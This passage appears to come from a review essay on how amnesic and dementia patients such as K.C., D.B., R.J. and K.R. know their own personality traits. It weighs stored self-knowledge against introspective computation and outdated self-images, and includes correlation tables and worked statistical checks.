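Ruby had found a gap in the argument, because the priming experiments test what happens when someone judges a trait but provide little evidence about how that person came to have a summary. In a reply published the same year, Klein addressed the gap with the computer-screen experiments, which he had done with Jeffrey Sherman. He argued that because the information about the stranger was new, the participants had little opportunity to draw on existing memories.

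This shows that people can form a summary without going back over old memories, but not that K.C. formed his that way. The participants were healthy, were learning about someone else, and did not have to overturn an opinion they had held for 30 years.

Klein also argued that his account was simpler, because a supporter of unconscious memories would have to explain, perhaps differently for each result, why priming appeared in some conditions and not in others. He added that the difference between K.C. and K.R. matched the difference in their semantic memories. But this comparison is weaker than it seems, because K.C. was also poor at learning new facts, and other patients with amnesia after medial temporal damage have described themselves as they were before their injuries. K.R.'s disease may also have damaged whatever unconscious memories she had.

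As Klein conceded, none of this rules out unconscious memories. But his explanation is simpler, because it doesn't require a store of event memories that nobody has been able to detect in K.C.

A running average keeps no record of the separate acts, and a test could make use of this. A researcher could let a patient watch a stranger do several helpful things, wait until the patient had forgotten them, and then tell him that one was a trick. If the patient lowered his opinion of the stranger more when the trick was the most impressive act than when it was a trivial one, he must have kept some information about the acts themselves.

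### Could he have noticed how he was inclined to act?

All of these explanations assume that K.C. had stored something about his new personality. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that he may not have needed to, and call their alternative "introspective computation". To decide whether he was adventurous, K.C. could have imagined a friend inviting him on a trip, noticed that he didn't feel like going, and concluded that he was not. The accident had changed his inclinations, so his answers would have changed too. Since he would not have needed to learn anything about himself, he might have given the same answers a week after his personality changed.

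An obvious objection is that K.C. was very bad at imagining things. He could not describe events that might happen to him in the future, and he had trouble reconstructing the details of fairy tales and Bible stories he had once known well. Juskenaite and colleagues reply that introspective computation doesn't require imagining a detailed scene. The person only has to keep a situation in mind for a few seconds and notice an emotional reaction or an urge to act.

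K.C. could probably do that much. His working memory was normal, and Gao and colleagues say he had access to his current thoughts and feelings. He could also choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, although he couldn't imagine himself spending the money. So he had preferences about situations he couldn't picture in any detail. To judge a trait such as "quiet", he might not have needed to imagine anything, because he could notice how little he was saying to the psychologist.

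K.C. could not have used introspection to find out what he used to be like. He would have needed knowledge from before the accident or information from his family. He may have used a different method to describe his present personality, so a correct description of his former one would not show that he had also stored a description of the present one.

Juskenaite and colleagues propose testing patients soon after their personalities change, before they have time to learn about the change. A patient who described his new personality correctly at that stage would have to be using introspection. The researchers knew of no study that had done this. Tulving tested K.C. more than ten years after the accident, by which time K.C. could have learned about his new personality in any of these ways. Tulving concluded that K.C. knew his own traits the same way he knew facts about the world.

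## Patient D.B., whose self-ratings survived damage to factual memory too

If K.C. knew his traits the same way he knew facts about the world, a person who loses many facts should also lose some knowledge of his traits. The cases of K.C. and W.J. could not test this, because K.C. had kept most of the facts he learned before his accident and W.J. had kept hers too. D.B. had lost much of his factual knowledge and could not recall a single event from his life, but he still described himself about as accurately as healthy people his age.

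Klein and colleagues had expected D.B.'s damaged semantic memory to make him worse at judging his own traits. They pointed out that W.J. and K.C. had shown only that people can judge their traits without recalling events, not that they use semantic memory to do it. To show that people do use semantic memory, the researchers needed a patient who judged his traits less well because his semantic memory was damaged.

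### What D.B. had lost

D.B. had a heart attack at 78 while playing basketball in November 1999. Paramedics found him without a pulse and revived him, but doctors concluded that a lack of oxygen had probably damaged his brain. A scan soon afterwards showed no acute damage, and another about four months later suggested some general brain shrinkage, so researchers cannot link his memory loss to a particular region.

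Klein and colleagues tested his memory about two months after the heart attack. He could repeat six digits, about as many as the two healthy controls. But he recalled only the last three words of a longer list, and he did no better than chance at recognising words he had seen earlier.

D.B. also took the cue-word test that W.J. had taken. Both controls recalled a specific event for each of the 24 words. D.B. had up to two minutes per word and plenty of encouragement, but did not recall a single specific event. He answered six of the words, but his family thought he had jumbled together fragments from different times in his distant past. Some traces of events may therefore have survived, although such muddled traces seem unlikely to have produced accurate ratings.

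His factual memory was better than this but well below normal. He answered 42% of 36 questions about his own life correctly, compared with 92% for the controls, and did worst on recent years. He knew where he was born and which high school he had attended, but not his birth year or the name of any childhood friend. He could name about nine items a minute from categories such as animals and fruits, while the controls named 14. He gave a good account of the American Civil War but said that British explorers had discovered the Americas around 1812.

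D.B.'s semantic memory was therefore damaged but far from destroyed. He understood questions, knew what ordinary words meant and could still recall about four in ten of the personal facts he was asked for. There is also little evidence about his general knowledge, because a medical problem ended the history test after three of its six cue words. If so many facts survived, his generalisations about himself might have survived by luck.

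### His ratings of himself and of his daughter

As well as rating himself on the 60 trait words, D.B. rated his daughter on them twice, a week apart, and she rated herself. The controls and their adult children did the same. The table gives the correlations.

| Ratings compared | D.B. | Controls (average) |
|---|---|---|
| His self-ratings, a week apart | .69 | .74 |
| His self-ratings and his child's ratings of him | .64 | .62 |
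| His ratings of his child, a week apart | .58 | .90 |
| His ratings of his child and the child's self-ratings | .23 | .61 |

In the first two rows, D.B. is about level with the controls. Flattery cannot easily explain this, because the correlation with the ratings of other people's parents is much lower (.30).

He did much worse when he rated his daughter, although the words and the four possible answers were the same. That rules out the explanation that he rated himself well only because choosing from four answers is easier than recalling a name or a date. It also makes it less likely that he rated himself by describing a typical person, since that should have worked for his daughter too.

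The correlation was low partly because his ratings of her changed from one test to the next, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything else. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the rater's retest reliability, which gives .23/√.58 = .30 for D.B. and .61/√.90 = .64 for the controls. The gap hardly narrows, so D.B. does seem to have known less about his daughter than the other parents knew about their children.

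His case also avoids a difficulty with K.C., who had more than ten years to learn his family's opinion of his new personality. D.B. had been ill for about two months and forgot things within moments, so his daughter could hardly have taught him what he was like after the heart attack. They may still have come to share an opinion of him in the decades before it.

D.B.'s behaviour during the tests is also suggestive. Most of the memory testing upset him, sometimes so much that the psychologists had to stop and let him recover. But he seemed to enjoy rating his traits, and occasionally explained an answer. Every explanation was a generalisation, such as "I always try to be considerate to others", and he never mentioned anything he had done.

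### How precise are these numbers?

A correlation of .64 based on 60 words is only an estimate. If each word counts as an independent observation, an approximate 95% interval is easy to calculate. Fisher's transformation converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3):

z = ½ ln[(1 + .64)/(1 − .64)] = 0.758

0.758 ± 1.96/√57 = 0.50 to 1.02

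Converting these limits back to correlations gives an interval of .46 to .77, so D.B. could have been noticeably worse than the controls, or better, and still produced the same result.

The true interval is wider, because ratings of similar words are not independent. If the 60 words were equivalent to only 30 independent ones, the interval would be .36 to .81. The correlation with his daughter's self-ratings was .23, with an interval of about −.03 to .46 if the words are treated as independent, so D.B. may have known nothing about her personality or a fair amount.

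These intervals show only how much the results might have varied if the researchers had picked different words. They don't apply to other patients or measure how much healthy parents of D.B.'s age differ from one another, which can't be estimated from two controls. The study gives good reason to think that D.B. knew a lot about his own traits, but it cannot establish that his self-knowledge was undamaged.

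### A separate store for one's own traits

Klein and his co-workers came to think that people have a specialised store for knowledge of their own traits. In the study of D.B., they wrote that a specialised part of semantic memory "cannot be ruled out", but leaned towards the idea that trait self-knowledge might be independent of both episodic and semantic memory. In another paper from the same year, *Is there something special about the self?*, Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) argued more directly that the two cases they discuss suggest such a subsystem within semantic memory.

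Some patients with brain damage lose their knowledge of animals but can still answer questions about tools and furniture, and others have the opposite problem. Many researchers conclude from such cases that semantic memory has parts that an injury can damage separately. If one part holds a person's knowledge of his own traits, D.B.'s injury may have spared it while damaging the rest.

A less unusual possibility is that memory has a part for knowledge about people in general. Other researchers had described a patient who kept his knowledge of famous people despite severe amnesia after oxygen loss. But Klein and colleagues thought this explanation did not fit D.B., who had lost much of what he knew about his daughter's personality and about his own life.

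A single store for all knowledge could also explain D.B.'s results. People think about their own character, and hear others comment on it, more often than they consider almost anyone else's. D.B.'s knowledge of his own character might have survived because he had learned it so thoroughly. An injury that weakened all his knowledge equally would first wipe out what he had learned less well.

The standard way to answer this objection is to find a patient with the reverse problem, who knows his daughter's traits but no longer knows his own. Such a patient would be hard to explain by saying that self-knowledge is stronger. Klein and Gangi base their case for a separate store on five patients, none of whom fits that description.

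### R.J., who may never have had normal memory for events

Klein's further evidence comes from R.J., a 21-year-old autistic man with an IQ of 63. He was very poor at recalling events from his life, and since his difficulties went back to infancy, he had probably never been able to recall them normally. Before his heart attack, D.B. could have worked out what he was like by thinking over his memories, but R.J. would have had few memories to think over at any age.

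R.J. rated himself as consistently as the controls did, with a retest correlation of .86 against their .78. His self-ratings correlated at .56 with his mother's ratings of him and at .49 with a teacher's, compared with .50 between control sons and their mothers. Klein and colleagues concluded that people can learn their own traits without consciously recalling what they have done. They left open whether R.J. had formed his conclusions about himself as events happened or later, from traces of events he could not consciously recall.

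Like D.B., R.J. had odd gaps in his factual knowledge. He answered 26 questions about animals, objects and foods by choosing "not at all", "somewhat" or "definitely". Three healthy boys close to his mental age of 12 answered the same questions. The boys' answers correlated with one another at .78 to .81, but R.J.'s correlated with theirs at only .18 to .33. He answered that a lemon is definitely a sweet fruit and that a cow is not at all a large animal. His answers about three weeks later correlated with his first set at .77, so he had not been answering at random.

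Because R.J.'s difficulties were with learning, Klein and colleagues went further than they could with D.B. They suggested that people may learn about their own personalities through a different mechanism from the one they use to learn about lemons and cows.

Klein, Cosmides and colleagues then asked whether R.J. could learn about other people's personalities. In *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits* (2004), they had him rate his mother, father and brother on 26 trait words. At first he seemed to know them well, because his ratings correlated with their self-ratings at .59 for his mother, .52 for his father and .48 for his brother.

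But R.J. had described all three as nearly the same person. His ratings of them correlated with one another at .75 to .89, and he gave all three the same answer on 17 of the 26 words. The relatives' self-ratings correlated with one another at only .41 to .46. R.J.'s brother, who is not autistic, also rated the parents quite differently from each other (a correlation of .37).

R.J. chose "somewhat" for 42% of the words about himself but only 13% of those about his family. Klein and colleagues suggest that people choose "somewhat" when they know someone's behaviour depends on the situation. An autistic person may find this hard to see in others, because he has trouble working out what they think is going on.

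These results support the idea that R.J. knew himself better than he knew his family, but they also expose a weakness in the evidence about his self-knowledge. He described three people in almost the same way, yet his ratings correlated at about .5 with their self-ratings, as high as the correlations between his own self-ratings and the ratings by his mother and teacher. T.M., a healthy boy of similar mental age, did tell his parents apart, but his ratings matched their self-ratings no better, at .52 and .47. A correlation of this size is therefore poor evidence that a rater knows what is distinctive about someone.

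R.J.'s self-ratings correlated with his ratings of his relatives at only about .40, so he was not simply describing himself as he described them. But the researchers who studied him do not report the kind of comparison that Klein and colleagues made for D.B., although they had collected the ratings needed for it. If R.J.'s ratings of his father matched his mother's ratings of R.J. nearly as well as his self-ratings did, his .56 correlation would be weak evidence that he knew his own personality.

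### People whose general knowledge is disappearing

Semantic dementia should be a more severe test than D.B.'s illness, because it gradually destroys a person's general knowledge. Juskenaite and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Duval and others in which people with this disease rated their own traits. The patients' ratings were comparable to those of healthy people.

This would be strong evidence against Tulving's view if the self-ratings were accurate, but no relatives rated the patients, so their accuracy is unknown. A group of patients could produce normal-looking ratings by describing a pleasant, ordinary person.

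*Preservation of Person-Specific Semantic Knowledge in Semantic Dementia* reports that people with the disease know more about those they have met than about those they know of only indirectly, which suggests that it spares more than self-knowledge. The researchers caution that the people we know personally are also the ones we encounter most often, have seen most recently and care about most. The same is true of ourselves, so the idea that well-learned and important knowledge survives longest explains this pattern at least as well as a separate store for the self does.

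### Judging a trait without looking it up

The explanations so far depend on D.B. having stored some description of himself. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that he may instead have worked out his answers on the spot by introspective computation, which they think might also explain K.C.'s self-knowledge. For example, to decide whether he was autonomous, he could have imagined a problem he did not know how to solve and noticed whether he felt inclined to tackle it himself or ask for help.

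This method should work because the goals and feelings that guide a person's everyday behaviour also produce the inclination he notices. It requires working memory and an understanding of the trait word. D.B. had both, with a normal digit span and relatively intact knowledge of word meanings. Someone with advanced semantic dementia might not know what "autonomous" means, and then introspection could not help him.

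Juskenaite and colleagues set two conditions for accurate answers. The person's behaviour must be fairly stable, or what he feels inclined to do during the test will not represent how he usually acts. He must also be able to judge his behaviour as others would. A man who correctly imagines himself shouting at a waiter will still misjudge how rude he is if he doesn't think the shouting is rude.

Introspection explains why D.B. could rate himself but not his daughter. He could notice his own inclinations, but to rate her he would have had to rely on what he remembered about her. Introspection could also explain why R.J. described himself in more detail than he described his family, and it may explain W.J.'s ratings too. She was still a college student when she rated her college self five days after her accident, so her current inclinations would have given roughly the right answers. She would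 have needed memories or stored facts only to rate herself as she had been in high school.

Some of D.B.'s answers fit this account better than others. He accepted "sad", which he could have judged from how he felt that day. He also accepted "prejudiced" and "ungrateful", which are harder to see how he could have noticed by imagining a situation. Ungrateful people usually feel that they have not been given much, rather than that they are ungrateful. A stored opinion, perhaps one he had heard from his family, seems a more natural source. When he remarked that he always tried to be considerate, he may have been reporting either an old belief about himself or an intention he noticed at that moment.

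### Telling the two explanations apart

D.B. would be expected to rate himself accurately and his daughter poorly whether he drew on a specialised memory store for his own traits or worked out his answers by introspection. Klein and colleagues do not report any change in his personality, so a description stored years earlier would have led to much the same answers as his inclinations on the day. Juskenaite and colleagues accept that the existing cases cannot settle the question.

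The test they propose, done soon after a change of personality, would distinguish between the two explanations, because a stored description would still describe the old personality. When they published the proposal in September 2016, they knew of no study that had run this test or had directly tested introspective computation in people with amnesia.

The experiment would be hard to run. The injury that changes a patient's personality may also impair his judgment of his own behaviour. If he described his old personality, researchers would not know whether he had relied on a stored description or had introspected and failed to see how his new behaviour looked to others. A correct description of the new personality would be much more informative. Even then, researchers would need an informant who, within days or weeks, had seen enough of the changed patient to rate him reliably.

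Another test would not require anyone's personality to change. For some traits, what people intend to do differs from what they do. A man who always means to leave on time but always arrives late would judge himself punctual if he imagined himself setting off early, but not if he relied on an accurate summary of his past behaviour. Researchers could ask informants which of a patient's traits show this gap. If a patient like D.B. made most of his mistakes on those traits, and healthy people of his age did not, he would probably be relying on introspection.

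## Patient K.R. and the outdated self-image in Alzheimer's disease

No one reported a change in D.B.'s personality, so his self-ratings could have come from an old description of himself or from how he felt inclined to act that day. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, had changed dramatically, according to her family. She described herself consistently, but apparently as she had been before she fell ill.

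*Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia* (Klein, Cosmides and Costabile, 2003) describes K.R., a 76-year-old woman who had worked as a high-school guidance counsellor for 35 years. Doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease in 2000, and she moved into an assisted-living home. By the time of the study, she could not name a pencil or put the numbers on a clock face. She sometimes believed that her late husband was alive, and her guesses about how long she had lived in the home ranged from two months to 14 years. She scored 9 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of orientation, memory and language on which any score below 23 is clearly abnormal.

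### Whose personality did she describe?

The researchers named traits one at a time, such as "stubborn", and K.R. said whether each described her. She went through the list again two weeks later. Her daughter and a caregiver at the home rated K.R.'s current personality, and their ratings agreed poorly with hers.

The researchers suspected that K.R. was describing her old self. To test this, they asked her daughter to go through the list again and describe K.R. as she had been before the illness. K.R.'s son-in-law also rated her as she had been then, and K.R. rated her daughter and her caregiver.

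| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| K.R.'s self-ratings, two weeks apart | .86 |
| K.R.'s self-ratings and her daughter's ratings of her now | .31 |
| K.R.'s self-ratings and her caregiver's ratings of her now | −.11 |
| K.R.'s self-ratings and her daughter's ratings of her before the illness | .59 |
| K.R.'s self-ratings and her son-in-law's ratings of her before the illness | .79 |
| K.R.'s ratings of her daughter and the daughter's self-ratings | .65 |
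| K.R.'s ratings of her caregiver, two weeks apart | .34 |
| K.R.'s ratings of her caregiver and the caregiver's self-ratings | .18 |

Klein and colleagues concluded that K.R. knew her former personality accurately but could no longer update that knowledge. On the running-average account, her average was intact but had stopped changing when she became ill.

### Is the gap between .31 and .59 reliable?

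Only the daughter rated both K.R.'s past and current personality, so the evidence that K.R.'s self-image is outdated depends heavily on the difference between .31 and .59.

Klein and colleagues do not say how many trait words were on the list, but judging from their significance levels, it probably had about 25, less than half as many as D.B. rated. They report that a correlation of .61 was significant at the .001 level, which requires about 26 words on an ordinary two-tailed test. A correlation of .34 was not significant even at the .10 level, but it would have been with many more than 25 words.

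With 25 words, the approximate 95% interval is −.10 to .63 for the correlation of .31, and .25 to .80 for the correlation of .59. The intervals overlap a lot, but the correlations could still differ significantly, because both use the same self-ratings. Testing the difference properly also requires the correlation between the daughter's two descriptions of her mother, which Klein and colleagues do not report. On the standard test, Williams's test, the difference would be significant only if the two descriptions correlated at about .7 or higher. If K.R. had changed dramatically, they should have correlated much less than that.

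The other two informants' ratings strengthen the case. The correlation is −.11 for the caregiver (interval −.48 to .30) and .79 for the son-in-law (interval .57 to .90), so the two almost certainly differ. But the caregiver had never met K.R. before her personality changed, and the son-in-law's reported ratings cover only her earlier personality. There is therefore good evidence that K.R. did not see herself as her caregiver saw her, but weaker evidence that her self-image matched any single observer's view of her old personality better than that same observer's view of her new one.

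### Fond memories of an earlier personality

The family may also have remembered K.R. as nicer than she was. If K.R. chose flattering words, her answers would agree well with those of a daughter who idealised her mother's past personality. The same daughter might be exhausted by the illness and rate her mother's present personality more harshly, so K.R.'s answers would agree less with that rating. K.R. would then seem to have an outdated self-image even if she had never known much about her own personality.

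Relatives do tend to report changes for the worse. In *Changes in personality traits in patients with Alzheimer's Disease*, the families of 30 recently diagnosed patients described them as more neurotic than before the illness, and less extraverted, conscientious and open. The disease may well have these effects, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the difference comes from the relatives' nostalgia.

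K.R.'s ratings of her caregiver are some evidence against the flattery explanation. If she had been choosing pleasant words for everyone, she would have chosen roughly the same ones for him both times, and her two sets of ratings would have correlated at much more than .34. She might still have flattered only herself and her daughter. Klein and colleagues could have checked for this in much the same way as they had for D.B., by comparing her self-ratings with ratings of two healthy women in the same home, who also took part in the study.

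### What she knew about other people

K.R. knew her daughter's personality about as well as she knew her own former one. Introspective computation works only for oneself, so it cannot explain what she knew about her daughter. She must have kept some stored knowledge of personality, which makes it more plausible that she also used stored knowledge when describing herself.

Klein and colleagues took the result as evidence of a specialised store for information about personality, both one's own and other people's. D.B.'s case had suggested a narrower store, for one's own traits. D.B. rated his own personality accurately but not his daughter's, so if a single store covers everybody's personality, his injury must have damaged only part of it.

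K.R. had known her caregiver for two and a half years but could hardly describe him. The two healthy women, who were 74 and 85, had known him for about as long, and their ratings of him correlated at .73 and .68 with his own, so old age does not explain K.R.'s difficulty. She forgot things within moments and may not have known whom the researchers were asking about. In either case, she had learned very little about someone she saw regularly, and she may have learned just as little about how she had changed.

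### Patients at an earlier stage

K.R. is one person with severe dementia. Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues studied 10 people with early Alzheimer's disease, 12 with frontotemporal dementia and 11 healthy people of similar age in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia* (2005). Frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain, and its early signs are usually changes in behaviour and personality more than memory loss.

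Everyone filled in a questionnaire about eight social traits, arranged in a circle with opposites facing each other. A close relative of each patient filled it in twice, describing the patient now and before the illness. For the earlier description, the healthy participants' relatives described them before retirement, or five years earlier if they had not retired. The table gives the average differences for three traits, on a scale where ten points is one standard deviation in the general population.

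| Group and trait | Change since onset, according to relatives | Self-rating minus relative's current rating | Self-rating minus relative's past rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, submissive | +12.8 | −12.3 | +0.5 |
| Alzheimer's, extraverted | −8.1 | +8.8 | +0.7 |
| Alzheimer's, dominant | −16.9 | +6.1 | −10.8 |
| Frontotemporal, submissive | +16.6 | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Frontotemporal, extraverted | −21.4 | +18.8 | −2.6 |
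| Frontotemporal, dominant | −16.0 | +8.9 | −7.1 |

The Alzheimer's patients resembled K.R. in how they rated their own submissiveness and extraversion. Their average self-ratings were within a point of how their relatives remembered them, and far from how their relatives saw them now. But they seemed to know that they had become less dominant. Their relatives reported a fall of 16.9 points in dominance, and the patients rated themselves 10.8 points below their relatives' rating of the past, so their self-ratings reflected nearly two-thirds of the change.

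This is odd, because dominance and submissiveness are opposites on this questionnaire. A patient who knows he has become less assertive should also know he has become more submissive. Perhaps people find it easier to stop claiming a flattering trait than to admit an unflattering one, in which case vanity explains some of the apparent failure to update.

Nostalgia in general is unlikely to explain most of the changes that the relatives reported. Healthy people's relatives also had to think back, but they reported almost no change in dominance or submissiveness. They did report that extraversion fell by 3.9 points, nearly half the decline in the Alzheimer's group, so nostalgia or ordinary ageing may account for part of the Alzheimer's group's decline. Illness may still make relatives idealise the past in a way that retirement does not.

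A bigger limitation is that these are group averages. If one patient rated himself 15 points above his past self and another 15 points below, their average would match the past perfectly although neither patient's rating did. The large spread of scores makes this a real possibility. Rankin and colleagues also added up the sizes of the differences between each person's self-ratings and the relative's current ratings. The totals averaged 95 for the Alzheimer's patients, 69 for the healthy people and 147 for those with frontotemporal dementia. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, but with ten patients and 11 controls, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

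Tolea and Galvin (2020) also found a fair amount of agreement in a larger and more recent comparison, *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*. They collected ratings from 79 patients at a memory clinic and their caregivers. About half of the patients had dementia, and most of the others had milder impairment. Agreement on four of the Big Five traits ranged from .40 to .49, similar to the usual figures for healthy people. These figures are intraclass correlations, which, unlike ordinary correlations, fall when one rater gives consistently higher scores. They found worse agreement in established dementia, but the estimates are imprecise, such as .34 for agreeableness, with an interval from .03 to .59.

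Tolea and Galvin point out that informants asked about a patient's lifelong traits often describe the patient as they were before the disease. A patient with an outdated self-image would agree with such an informant, and researchers would count the agreement as good self-knowledge.

### Patients who said they had changed

Perrine Ruby, who later questioned Klein's account of how K.C. learned about his new personality, proposed a different cause of these disagreements. In *Perspective taking to assess self-personality* (2008), Ruby, Collette and colleagues suggested that patients may be unable to see themselves from other people's perspective. For example, a patient who cannot tell that he is embarrassing people would have difficulty discovering that he is rude.

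Researchers tested 14 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy older people in a brain scanner. Participants judged how well 40 adjectives described themselves and a relative, and guessed how the relative would answer. The relative made the same judgments. Patients were worse at guessing their relatives' answers, matching them on 44% of the words compared with 51% for the healthy group. When describing themselves, patients matched their relatives' answers on 44% of the words, compared with 50% for the healthy group, but this difference was not significant.

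These percentages are hard to interpret. The researchers had reduced the four possible answers to two, so two people answering at random would match on about half the words, and healthy people did no better than that. Participants had only five seconds per word, and missed answers may have lowered the scores. But if healthy people score around chance, a small deficit in patients is weak evidence about how well they know themselves.

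The most direct challenge to the idea of a frozen self-image comes from *Dorsomedial prefrontal metabolism and unawareness of current characteristics of personality traits* (Jedidi, Feyers and colleagues, 2014), which compared 37 Alzheimer's patients with healthy older people. The patients were in the early stages of the disease, according to *Self-unconsciousness* (2013), an article from the researchers' university, the Université de Liège. They rated themselves on 40 items, both as they were now and as they had been ten years before. A relative or friend also rated them for both periods.

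The patients disagreed with their relatives about their present personality more than healthy people did. They described about as much change over ten years as the healthy people did, and their current self-ratings differed significantly from their relatives' ratings of both their past and present personality. If the patients had been repeating a description from before the illness, they should have reported little change, and their current self-ratings should have matched their relatives' ratings of the past. Juskenaite and colleagues therefore conclude that the patients were probably not relying on knowledge of their former selves.

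That conclusion is too strong, because ten years ago is not the same as just before the illness. If a patient's self-image stopped updating three years ago, when the disease began, it would still include the seven years of ordinary change before that. She would therefore say that she had changed, and her description of herself would differ from her relatives' description of her ten years ago. She might also report some change just because she knows that people slow down as they age. If she saw herself more favourably than her family ever had, her ratings would differ from theirs for any period.

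The results count against the simplest version of the frozen-self account, in which patients describe themselves as they were long ago and think they have never changed. Rankin and colleagues' question about the time before the illness better tests whether the self-image stopped updating when the illness began.

### Failing to learn about the change

Researchers sometimes call a self-image that no longer takes in new information a "petrified self". The idea fits K.R. well. An inability to learn about personality would alone explain why she described her old self and why she could describe her daughter but not her caregiver. This explanation also fits the review *Self-awareness in Dementia*, which found that patients with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease typically keep factual knowledge about themselves but find it harder to relive their past.

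But memory loss cannot fully explain other patients' inaccurate views of themselves. People with frontotemporal dementia usually have no major memory problem early on, yet they had the least accurate self-view in Rankin and colleagues' study. *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* found an even more striking gap in 15 such patients. Their median score for increased apathy was 1 when they rated themselves and 38 when informants rated them. For disinhibition, the scores were 0 and 19.

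Severe amnesia does not always seem to leave patients with an outdated self-image either. K.C. apparently described his new personality, although the seven patients in *Who Are You?*, who had medial temporal lobe damage, were more like K.R.

### Failing to see one's own behaviour as others do

Juskenaite and colleagues think K.R.'s problem was in judging her own behaviour, so she might have snapped at the staff and still called herself patient. This would explain why people with frontotemporal dementia, who can remember what they did yesterday, still describe themselves so inaccurately.

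Jedidi and colleagues' results support this explanation, because difficulty in taking another person's perspective accounted for most of the patients' unawareness of their personality. But the two measures may overlap. Ruby and colleagues scored perspective-taking by comparing a patient's guess about his wife's answer with her actual answer. If Jedidi and colleagues did the same, the wife's ratings entered into both scores, which would partly explain why the scores were related.

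Loss of judgment best explains K.R.'s self-ratings on unflattering words like "rude", which depend on how others react. It works less well for "quiet", since a woman who used to chat all day should be able to notice that she now says very little. It also doesn't explain why K.R. knew so much more about her daughter than about her caregiver. Explaining that difference requires a memory problem as well, which could account for her self-ratings without any loss of judgment.

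Juskenaite and colleagues also mention the possibility that K.R.'s symptoms came and went, and happened to be absent when she rated herself. They do not favour this explanation, and her retest correlation of .86 makes it unlikely, because the symptoms would have had to be absent both times.

Researchers could distinguish failed learning from poor judgment by showing a patient a film of an actor who behaves as she now does. If she called the actor irritable but herself even-tempered, it would mean that she can still recognise irritability but has not learned that she is now irritable. If she did not find the actor irritable either, her judgment would be at fault.

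### Not knowing that one is ill

Many people with Alzheimer's disease do not realise that anything is wrong with them, a symptom called anosognosia. *Multi-modal Neuroimaging Phenotyping of Mnemonic Anosognosia in the Aging Brain* cites estimates that between 20% and 80% of patients are unaware of their memory loss. One possible explanation for K.R.'s outdated ratings is that she did not know she was ill.

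Explaining the disagreement between a patient's ratings and a relative's by unawareness may only redescribe it, because researchers usually measure unawareness of personality change by the size of that disagreement. *Unawareness of Illness in Neurological Disorders* traces unawareness to the same sort of causes, with some researchers attributing it to a failure to update memory and others to frontal lobe damage.

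Patients' awareness of their illness does seem to be related to how they rate themselves. Juskenaite and colleagues describe a study in which people with early Alzheimer's disease, who were still aware of their symptoms, rated themselves more negatively than healthy people. In another study, people with moderate or advanced disease had a fairly positive view of themselves. But patients who know they are ill also tend to be more depressed, and depression could make their self-ratings lower without making those ratings more accurate.

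The results from Rankin and colleagues' Alzheimer's patients are also hard to explain by unawareness of illness alone. The patients recognised much of their loss of dominance but almost none of their increase in submissiveness, and a patient who simply did not know she was ill should have missed both.

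## Seven patients with medial temporal damage whose self-ratings were stable but out of date

K.R.'s dementia affected much more than her memory, so it is hard to tell which of her losses left her with an outdated view of herself. People whose amnesia followed a brain injury rather than a progressive disease provide a better test of the role of memory loss. *Who Are You?* (McKenna Garland and colleagues, 2021) describes seven such patients. They resembled K.R. more than K.C., because their self-descriptions seemed to fit who they were before their injuries.

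### Five retests and two descriptions from each caregiver

Garland and her co-workers found the patients through a registry of people with neurological damage. All seven had damage to the medial temporal lobes and a rare, severe form of anterograde amnesia. The researchers wanted to know what declarative memory contributes to people's view of their own personality. (Declarative memory is the collective name for episodic and semantic memory.)

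The patients rated themselves on the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire, in five retest periods over a year. Their caregivers also rated them, first as they were at the time and then as they had been before the injury.

Two of Garland's co-authors, Daniel Tranel and Justin Feinstein, had earlier studied a patient called Roger. In 1980 a viral infection destroyed his hippocampus and amygdala on both sides of the brain, along with much of the surrounding tissue. For *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, Roger completed the same questionnaire twice, a year apart, and his mother and sister also rated him. The researchers concluded that his self-awareness was preserved. They also compared his ratings with those of 796 men in their fifties to see whether he described himself as unusual in any way.

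The seven patients described themselves consistently over the year, but their self-ratings differed from their caregivers' ratings. These differences shrank when the caregivers described the patients as they had been before the injury. Garland and colleagues concluded that people can keep a stable sense of self without forming new declarative memories, but may need such memories to update it.

### What the stable ratings add

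Earlier patients had rated themselves only twice, usually a few weeks apart at most, with retest correlations between .69 and .86. A year is a much harder test of stability, and repeated ratings also make it less likely that a patient disagreed with his caregiver only because he was having a bad day. If a single set of self-ratings has a reliability of .74, as W.J.'s did, the standard formula for the average of five sets gives

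(5 × .74) / (1 + 4 × .74) = .93

So there should be little random error left in the average, although averaging does nothing to correct a mistaken belief.

Stability also doesn't show how the patients judged their traits. A patient who consulted an old summary of himself would give the same answers all year, and so would one who noticed how he was inclined to act, if his inclinations stayed the same. The comparison with the past is more informative because it suggests that the patients' answers were out of date. That seems to be evidence against introspective computation, which should describe the patient as he is now.

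### Could the caregivers be responsible for the difference?

The finding relies on caregivers to describe each patient's present personality and to recall what it was before the injury. This is better than in K.R.'s case, where only one of the three informants described her at both times. But each caregiver knew which description was of the healthy person and which was of the injured one.

Suppose that a man's agreeableness has not changed. He rates himself 4.0 on a five-point scale, and his wife remembers him as a 4.0 too. But looking after him has exhausted her, and she now rates him 3.3. His self-rating differs from her rating of him now by 0.7 and matches her rating of him in the past, so it appears out of date even though only her opinion has changed.

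Dementia researchers take this kind of distortion seriously and recognise that the burden of caregiving may colour caregivers' descriptions of patients. In Tolea and Galvin's memory-clinic sample, informants rated patients lower on openness and agreeableness than the patients rated themselves. This is indirect evidence that informants are sometimes harsher than patients, though it doesn't show whose ratings were right.

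A study could check for distress by adding patients who have normal memory but whose disabilities make similar demands on their families, such as people with severe spinal injuries. These patients' self-ratings should also appear out of date if caregivers' exhaustion explains the result, but not if memory loss does.

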